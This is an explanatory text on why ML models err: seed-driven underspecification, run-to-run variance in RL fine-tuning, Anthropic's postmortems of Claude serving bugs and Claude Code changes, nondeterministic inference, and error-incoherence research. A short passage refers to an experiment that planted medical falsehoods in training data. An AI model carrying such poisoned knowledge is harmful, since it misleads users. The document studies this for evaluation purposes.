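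A large network often has more adjustable weights than its training examples can determine, just as the equation x + y = 10 doesn't determine x. Many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and the random starting weights influence which setting training reaches. These settings often score about the same on a held-out test, because the test examples resemble the training examples.

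D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. At first, each infected person infects β others per day, and people stay infectious for D days on average. The number of infections initially grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, the rate is 0.2, or about 22% growth a day, both when β = 1.2 and D = 1 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20.

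The two epidemics look the same for weeks and then diverge. In this model, the largest share of the population that is infected at any one time is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

If people stay infectious for one day, R is 1.2 and infections peak at about 1.5% of the population. If they stay infectious for 20 days, R is 5 and infections peak at 48%. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious would help a forecaster choose between the two, but more early case counts would not.

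A stress test uses specially chosen inputs to check some behaviour of a trained model that its score on held-out data does not show. D'Amour and colleagues train several models that differ only in small details such as the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. They confirm that the models score about the same on held-out data and then compare the models' results on stress tests.

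For language, the researchers pretrained BERT, a model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The stress test used sentences that named one of the two people by profession and in which the context made clear whom the pronoun referred to. The researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the model's answer for each profession, and correlated this with the percentage of its workers who are women. A model unaffected by the stereotype would show no correlation.

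The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Accuracy barely predicted which models relied on the stereotype. Its rank correlation with the stress-test result was 0.08 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.28). Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to resemble each other, so part of the difference between models was already present after pretraining.

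The medical-imaging experiment used ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. AUC varied more across the ten models on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set. Smaller test sets produce more scatter, but the difference in spread was still statistically significant after accounting for this (one-sided p = 0.007). This is good evidence that the seed affects performance on the new camera type, but ten models and one new camera type are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

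Models can also fail in deployment because they learned a misleading clue from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the data, so a model that used them scored better on held-out images. Training runs with different random seeds would all tend to learn this clue, so comparing them would do little to reveal the fault.

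### How much the seed changes current language models

In recent work on language models, a "seed" may control the randomness in training or in how a finished model picks its tokens, and the two are easy to confuse. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine finished models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on mathematics tests of only 30 or 40 questions. The gains reported for several models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers, fell within the range of scores from rerunning the model they were trained from. The seeds in this study controlled how a finished model picked its tokens, so the 5 to 15 points don't measure how much training runs differ.

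Several papers from 2026 do repeat the training. *Correctness vs Efficiency* covers RL on programming problems, while *The Illusion of Diversity* and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* cover mathematics. *QLPO* tests a method for shortening answers, and *PRIOR* trains a model to use tools on questions about images and charts. *Where and What to Reward?* mixes mathematics with open-ended chat. Where a paper compares a new method with standard RL, the table gives the spread for standard RL. SD stands for standard deviation.

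| Source | Model size | Training runs | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 per setting | SD of about 0.5 points or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 per setting | SD about 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 billion | 3 each | SD 0.46 and 0.44 points, averaged over six tests |
| *QLPO* | 3 and 7 billion | 3 each | SD 0.7 and 0.5 points, averaged over five tests |
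| *PRIOR*, less stable of two starting points | 7 billion | 3 | SD 1.08 points over five tests together, 3.36 on one of them |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | 7 billion | 3 | 7.6% to 8.7% |
| *Where and What to Reward?* | – | 2 | at most 2.1 points apart, except 4.0 on one test |

Most of these spreads are about a point or less, far below the numbers for small tests of finished models. But averaging over several tests hides some of the variation, as the 3.36 points in *PRIOR* illustrate. Three runs are also too few to measure a spread well. If results follow a bell curve, an SD of 0.5 points from three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 3.1 points for the true SD. With ten runs, the interval would shrink to about 0.34 to 0.91 points.

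The spread determines how many runs a researcher needs to establish that a new training method is better. If σ is the SD between runs and δ the true gain, an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 15.7 (σ/δ)²

runs of each method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, warns against claiming a 2-point gain in accuracy from a single run. By the formula, such a gain needs about 98 runs of each method if the SD is 5 points. With an SD of 1 point it needs about four, or slightly more because the formula is too optimistic for so few runs. Using the same seeds for both methods can help. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the smaller model's three paired gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, much closer together than its separate scores would suggest.

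Larger models aren't always stable across seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. The models reasoned in Greek every time, at an average length of 132 to 152 words, but their accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. A researcher who had run each recipe once, with a different seed each time, could easily have mistaken an effect of the seed for an effect of the recipe.

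### Differences that average accuracy leaves out

Two models with the same accuracy can be right about different questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned models that are each correct on 60% of questions but agree on only 20%. This is the minimum possible, since two sets that each contain 60% of the questions must overlap by at least 20%. Real pairs will usually agree more, but equal scores don't rule this out.

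In *QLPO*, three standard RL runs of the 7-billion-parameter model had a mean accuracy of 68.7%, with an SD of 0.5 points. Their average response length varied more, with a mean of 9,256 tokens and an SD of 1,076. Customers who pay by the token could therefore pay noticeably different amounts for models with nearly the same test scores.

Chance differences between training runs can reverse a conclusion about a model's behaviour. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far a model's actions depend on its written reasoning. Three runs with a reward for accuracy gave values of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and three with a reward for faithful reasoning gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Comparing only the second runs would make the faithfulness reward look much better, while comparing only the third runs would make it look worse.

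Safety results also vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for several models, each fine-tuned with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of the model's answers contributed to this gap, so training alone may account for less. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, so the direction of the effect was much more stable than its size.

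Overall accuracy reveals such differences for some behaviours but not for others. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares error rates between groups of speakers after repeated training of a speech model. In one comparison, the spread between training runs was 8.9 times the uncertainty due to the choice of test recordings. A measure of the gap between accents correlated at 0.94 with the overall error rate, so a run with a larger gap had usually trained badly overall. For gender, the correlation was 0.004. A developer who picked the run with the lowest overall error would probably get a small accent gap too, but would be choosing the gender gap at random.

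### What retraining can and cannot isolate

A comparison of clean and corrupted data needs several training runs of each kind, because results can vary with the random seed. Harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 between seeds, although for a different model and measure, so a 4.8% increase based on one clean and one corrupted model could include a sizeable seed effect. The experiment also doesn't estimate how much of a chatbot's bad medical advice comes from falsehoods already on the web, because it used deliberately planted text, whereas the training set may contradict ordinary misinformation many times.

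Repeating the training with the same data isolates the effect of the random choices, but it can't detect a fault that every run shares, such as the reliance on ink marks. It also doesn't rule out the data as a cause, since adding photographs from the new type of camera to the training set might have made the ten retinal models agree. A mistake that appears only with some seeds counts as a training error, but like the invented birthdays, it can be fixed in more than one way.

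Most of the recent experiments also vary only the last stage of training, starting each time from the same pretrained model. BERT's stereotypes also depended on the pretraining seed, but far fewer people have studied the effect of that seed in modern language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, but their largest model has 410 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as most models in the table above. They say that researchers still lack the resources to study the stability of pretraining systematically. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even fine-tuning is not commonly compared across several seeds, because it costs too much.

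Frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, cost far more to train, and companies rarely train one twice just to compare the results, so how much they vary with the seed is mostly unknown. It is also unclear how this variation changes with model size. The 32-billion-parameter models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* were steadier than those with 7 billion, but the even larger Greek-language model's accuracy depended more on the seed than on any change of recipe.

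A finished model's training seed is fixed, so a fault caused by an unlucky seed looks to users like any other consistent fault. Variation between seeds matters when the developer trains a replacement, which may match the old model's benchmark scores but fail on different inputs.

### Would broader tests find these faults?

The experiments support the view that the tests were too narrow and that developers should use better ones. Alber and colleagues found the corruption by grading responses to adversarial prompts, and D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between their models by using stereotyped professions and a new camera. A targeted test in *When Helpfulness Backfires* showed that models produced medical misinformation on request even when they had the knowledge to recognise that the request made no sense. A test of their knowledge would have missed this fault. *Embracing Large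 Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for hospitals, recommends testing for misinformation and comparing outputs with biomedical knowledge bases, since benchmark scores alone can't establish safety.

But somebody has to think of the right test, and passing one stress test is little evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned their five BERT copies 20 times each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on one standard test ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. The models differed much more on most of the stress tests, which covered problems such as spelling errors, negation and misleading word overlap. Results on different stress tests were usually only weakly correlated, except for some pairs that tested the same weakness.

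Tests built from past failures have a similar limitation. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a hallucination test with 260 prompts, of which 131 had produced hallucinations every time in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Such prompts can show whether a newer model repeats known mistakes, but they are less likely to uncover a planted falsehood about a topic the test leaves out.

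The knowledge-graph check is broader because it can be used on any medical claim the graph covers, including those no test author anticipated. It wouldn't reveal that a model relies on gender stereotypes or reads images from a new camera badly, since neither fault has to involve a false medical statement.

Once a suitable test exists, fixing an underspecified model may reduce its accuracy only slightly, because by definition other models fit the data just as well. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary example with a system that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, relying partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health. A version trained without the time stamps predicted just as well on held-out patients. They also emphasize that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it, so a developer who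 retrains the model has to run the tests again.

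## Errors introduced when a model is run

Faults from data and training stay in a model's weights until the developer changes those weights. Answers can also get worse while the weights stay the same, because a lot of software and hardware lies between the weights and the user. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an unusually well-documented case, in which three infrastructure bugs degraded the responses of Claude models in August and early September 2025, although the models had not changed. One of the bugs was in the step that picks each token.

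### What temperature does

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

The table applies this to the bridge example, treating each year as a single token and dividing the 10% not assigned to 1931 or 1913 equally among ten other years.

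| Temperature | 1931 | 1913 | All other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.6% | 19.6% | 43.8% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work for T = 0, so "temperature zero" by convention means always picking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Like taking a vote, greedy decoding helps only if the most probable answer is right.

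Many services also discard very improbable tokens before picking one. Claude's software keeps tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

### Three bugs in Claude's servers

| | Wrong servers | Corrupted output | Faulty token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began (2025) | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
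| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | not published | not published |
| Fix or rollback | from 4 September | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Short requests got worse answers on these servers, though the postmortem doesn't explain why. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers, and the share peaked on 31 August. The bug affected a much smaller share of requests made through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet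 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Asking again in the same conversation was unlikely to help, and some users were affected much more than average.

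The second bug was a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. This could put a Thai greeting in an answer to an English question or an obvious syntax error in a program.

The history of the third bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Anthropic's models run across many chips, so finding that token means comparing numbers on different chips. The models computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code into chip instructions, converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. As a result, different operations could give different results for which token was most probable.

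In the bridge example, if the software drops 1931, it answers 1913 at temperature zero and two times out of three (0.2/0.3) at temperature one. In both cases, the model still gives the right year the highest probability.

The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they deployed a rewrite they believed had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). Even switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. It could not reproduce the bug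 on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late August because the first complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Its evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A test average can hide such faults, just as it can hide vaccine misinformation. Suppose accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on requests sent to the wrong servers. Average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points if 0.8% of requests went there, and by 3.2 points if 16% did. The score on a 500-question test has a random uncertainty of about 1.8 points, so the first drop would be undetectable and the second could be mistaken for noise. A test run on a correctly configured server would show no drop.

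Complaints were a better sign that something was wrong, but they did little to help engineers locate the fault. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users noticed nothing. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints surged on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

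Anthropic changed its diagnosis several times. In its first notice, it blamed an update to its serving software for 56.5 hours of degraded Opus 4.1 responses. The developer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the notice remarkable because complaints about degraded quality often turn out to be unfounded. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had resolved two separate bugs by 9 September but was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. It published its account of three bugs on 17 September.

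Some outside engineers thought Anthropic relied too much on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, who noticed that unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, appeared to be missing. The criticism is fair for the third bug, because a program can compare an approximate list of the most probable tokens with an exact one without using a benchmark. But the test would have had to include one of the batch sizes that triggered the bug to catch it.

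### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the scaffold. The company says its API, through which other programs call the models, was unaffected.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, so that Claude did less reasoning before it answered. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, and most users kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.
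- On 26 March, it shipped a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in final responses unless the task required more. Anthropic reversed this on 20 April.

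The bug in the second change got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, made it harder to reproduce inside the company. It took more than a week to find the cause. The tests didn't match how at least some people used the product. Anthropic calls resumed sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he wrote about the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

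Anthropic had tested the length limits internally for several weeks without seeing any harm. It later found the problem by removing lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) and checking the effect on a wider range of tests. On one of them, the length limits lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% each.

Many users disliked how Anthropic had handled the complaints. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some felt "gaslit" because the company's early statements had implied that nothing was wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published a week before the postmortem, mentions the theory that users had simply got used to Claude and become more aware of its flaws. When Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post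 about how to change the effort setting. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug six days before the article appeared.

Others suspected that Anthropic was trying to save computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but has said it never degrades its models on purpose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who thought "latency" was a convenient excuse for deleting old reasoning. Anthropic's own account does mention heavy usage, but as a problem for users, since resuming a very long session could consume much of their usage limit. The public evidence is not enough to establish the motive.

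It's also unclear whether the three changes explain all the complaints. According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and concluded that Claude's reasoning had become shallower from February onwards, before the earliest change in the postmortem, which dates from March. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that one February update had only hidden the reasoning, which could make Claude seem to reason less. But he also said that on 9 February Opus 4.6 had begun adjusting its amount of reasoning by default, a change the postmortem doesn't discuss. According to InfoQ, Reddit users have also reported that Claude Code passes more tasks than expected to the cheaper Haiku model, and that the brevity instructions remained after Anthropic said it had removed them.

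But some of the evidence against Anthropic was flawed. A widely shared post claimed that Opus 4.6 lost 15 points of accuracy on a hallucination benchmark, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run used six tasks and the later one used 30. VentureBeat reports that the score on the six shared tasks fell by only about two points.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

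Identical requests at temperature zero can get different answers even when nothing is broken. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

A model performs huge numbers of such additions for every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why their order varies. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and its software splits the sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. The answer to a request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

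A model can give different answers to the same prompt when the server batches it with different requests, which the user can't control. If the whole batch is the same, the server will normally return the same answers. Engineers often attribute the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this isn't the main cause, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time.

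The lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so different answers don't always mean that one is wrong.

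The lab then rewrote the relevant operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software, although the lab hadn't put much work into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted the approach.

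Such differences can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers and another updates the weights, and their arithmetic may differ slightly. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced exactly the same numbers.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much rounding changes test scores by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points, for models run in the common bf16 format. AIME'24 has 30 mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500.

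| Model | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 |

The 9.15-point figure is an extreme result from one model on a very small test, where it amounts to fewer than three problems. The two reasoning models vary more because they write much longer answers, with many places where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once two answers differ in one token, everything after it can differ too.

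Using 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) almost eliminated the differences but doubled memory use and running time. Averaging over many answers is another option. When Yuan and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem at temperature 0.7, the first model's average accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points across six set-ups. The score from a single run at temperature zero can depend heavily on the machine, even though it looks more exact than a score from random sampling.

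Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions changes because of how parallel threads are scheduled, which Thinking Machines Lab disputes. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues don't depend on which explanation is right, because the team varied the hardware and batch size directly.

Anthropic's bugs made answers worse on average, but there is no evidence here that the rounding differences caused by adding numbers in a different order do the same.

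### Different providers and scaffolds

Several companies may run the same open-weight model and sell access to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested how much the choice of provider affects scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, averaging four runs per provider. The differences were especially large for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives scores, read from Epoch's chart, of about 80% for Together and Fireworks and less than 40% for Mancer and AtlasCloud.

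Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, so the weaker providers' scores don't mean that 60% of the answers they returned were wrong. Mancer and AtlasCloud sometimes returned empty or truncated responses, and Mancer also rejected requests for exceeding its rate limits. If a provider returns a usable response to half of the questions and 80% of those are correct, it scores 40%. That score is fair to the service, because a customer does lose the missing answers, but it is very misleading about the model. Epoch normally resolves such errors before it publishes a benchmark score.

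Fireworks did well when Epoch called it directly, but returned errors and truncated responses through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. In another case, OpenRouter's setting for reasoning effort didn't reach Amazon Bedrock properly, so OpenAI's gpt-oss model performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch also found that providers served new models such as GLM-4.6 worse than established ones, which is a problem because people most want test results for new models.

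By comparison, changing the prompt and temperature made little difference on this test. Average scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference Epoch AI doesn't consider statistically significant with only 198 questions.

The scaffold matters more when a model has to act through tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. Such a gap can arise without any fault in either scaffold, because one may offer better tools or instructions. The additional failures are inference errors for someone who uses the worse scaffold. But when someone compares two models, the scaffold is part of the test, so scores from different scaffolds can't show which model is better. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using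 leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

### Separating a serving fault from a model fault

An operator can find out whether the serving system is at fault by running the same test prompts through the production system and a reference implementation with the same weights. The reference implementation may be slow, but it uses exact methods and precise arithmetic. If only the production system gives bad answers, the fault lies in serving. If both do equally badly, the weights or the prompt are more likely to be the cause, unless the two implementations share a bug.

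The operator can check for bugs better by giving both systems the same preceding text and comparing their probabilities for the next token than by comparing whole answers, since even a healthy server produced 80 different texts about Feynman. Rounding usually causes small differences in these probabilities, while a serious bug can cause large ones. The operator should also compare which tokens remain available for selection, because Claude's third bug arose after the model had computed its probabilities.

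The tests have to continue after a release and go through the same routing as users' requests, as Anthropic promised in 2025. If a fault affects a share q of requests, the number of independent test requests needed for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

For a 95% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once, a tester needs about 373 requests if 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, but only 18 if 16% do. Sticky routing keeps sending a conversation to the same server, so each of these requests must start a new conversation. A stray Thai word is easy to detect in a single response, but detecting a slight loss of quality requires many more responses and a comparison between servers.

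For an agent, the fixed prompt must include everything the scaffold sends. Replaying users' questions through Anthropic's API would not have revealed the Claude Code problems of 2026, because the faults were in the effort setting, the saved reasoning and the system prompt. An operator can save complete requests and restore the old version of one component at a time. Some tests should also resume old sessions. After the April postmortem, Anthropic promised to test every change to the system prompt more broadly, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the public version.

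Outsiders have fewer options. For an open-weight model, Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own API as the reference, although evaluators may not want to send it private test questions. Customers of a closed model can't run the weights. They can repeat fixed prompts over several weeks and notice if the answers get worse, but they usually can't tell whether the company changed the model, the servers or the scaffold.

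## Consistent and inconsistent errors in a single model

Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it the same question thirty times and count the answers. The model may give the same wrong answer every time, or it may be right on some attempts and wrong on others. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses such repetitions to divide a finished model's errors into a consistent and an inconsistent part. This division is useful for deciding how to reduce errors, but the conclusions the paper draws from it about the goals of future AI systems are much harder to support.

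### Bias and variance over repeated attempts

Write each answer to a four-option question as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others (a one-hot vector). Let y be the vector for the correct answer, f the vector for one attempt, and m the average of f over many attempts. With E standing for the average over attempts, the squared error splits exactly into two parts:

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − m‖² + E‖f − m‖².

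The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. For a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

| Behaviour on one question | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
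| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| All four options equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

An accurate model can have a high error-incoherence. If a model is right with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the error is 2(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. The third model in the table has the highest error-incoherence and by far the lowest error.

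For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use a different loss, −log f(c*), where f(c*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. This loss splits in a similar way:

E[−log f(c*)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)].

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far the probabilities q are from p. The first term corresponds to the squared bias and the second to the variance. The average f̄ is a geometric mean, with f̄(c) proportional to exp(E[log f(c)]).

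Since log 0 is infinite, Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale. This makes a large difference with one-hot answers. The model that is right half the time has an error-incoherence of 50% under squared error but about 95% under the KL formula. They found similar trends with both losses, but a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which loss was used.

In the classical use of this decomposition, researchers average over repeated training runs with different data or seeds. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the sampling and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that always dates the bridge to 1913, and the other half produce one that always gives the correct date, 1931. Half of the error across the training runs is then variance, but for someone who has only one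 of the faulty models, all of the error is bias.

### What the team tested

The team ran its experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It took at least 30 samples per question unless otherwise noted.

- **Multiple choice.** The models answered GPQA and 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each question came with ten different sets of worked examples, and the team sampled three answers for each set. Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models gave a probability for every option, so they could express doubt.
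- **Programming.** The team ran every task in SWE-bench Verified 30 times. It recorded which unit tests the resulting code passed and measured the squared distance from passing them all.
- **Safety questions.** These asked, for example, how a model would respond to being disconnected. Some had answer options. For the open-ended ones there was no target, so the team could measure only how much the answers varied. It did this by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
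- **A synthetic task.** The team trained small networks, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and computed the error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. It was nearly the same for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones made fewer errors. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the dominance of variance on long tasks their most robust finding. The multiple-choice safety questions are weaker evidence for it, because the paper leaves out question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

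Differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain the pattern, even though accuracy also fell as reasoning got longer. To control for difficulty, the team split the attempts at each question into those above and below its median length, so both groups contained the same questions. The longer attempts still had much higher error-incoherence, while average accuracy was similar.

But this doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. A short argument may be able to make only one answer to a question plausible, while a long argument could do so for several, so long attempts would vary more because of the question. The similar average accuracy may also hide differences between questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mainly on questions a model solves some of the time. On those, accuracy is highest when the reasoning is about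 as long as in the average correct attempt or slightly shorter.

When the team raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The fall was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts, but the budget was the only factor the researchers controlled. In earlier work that the paper cites, Ghosal and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning by inserting the word "Wait", and the models' answers became more varied. The effect of extra reasoning therefore seems to depend on how researchers induce it.

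Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and collected eight answers per question on five tests. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the probability was 0.77 with reasoning and 0.65 without.

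The two findings are compatible because Althoubi's measure excludes correct answers. A model that is right half the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option gets the maximum score of 1 on that measure but has an error-incoherence of 50%. Althoubi also compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare longer with shorter reasoning.

### Larger models

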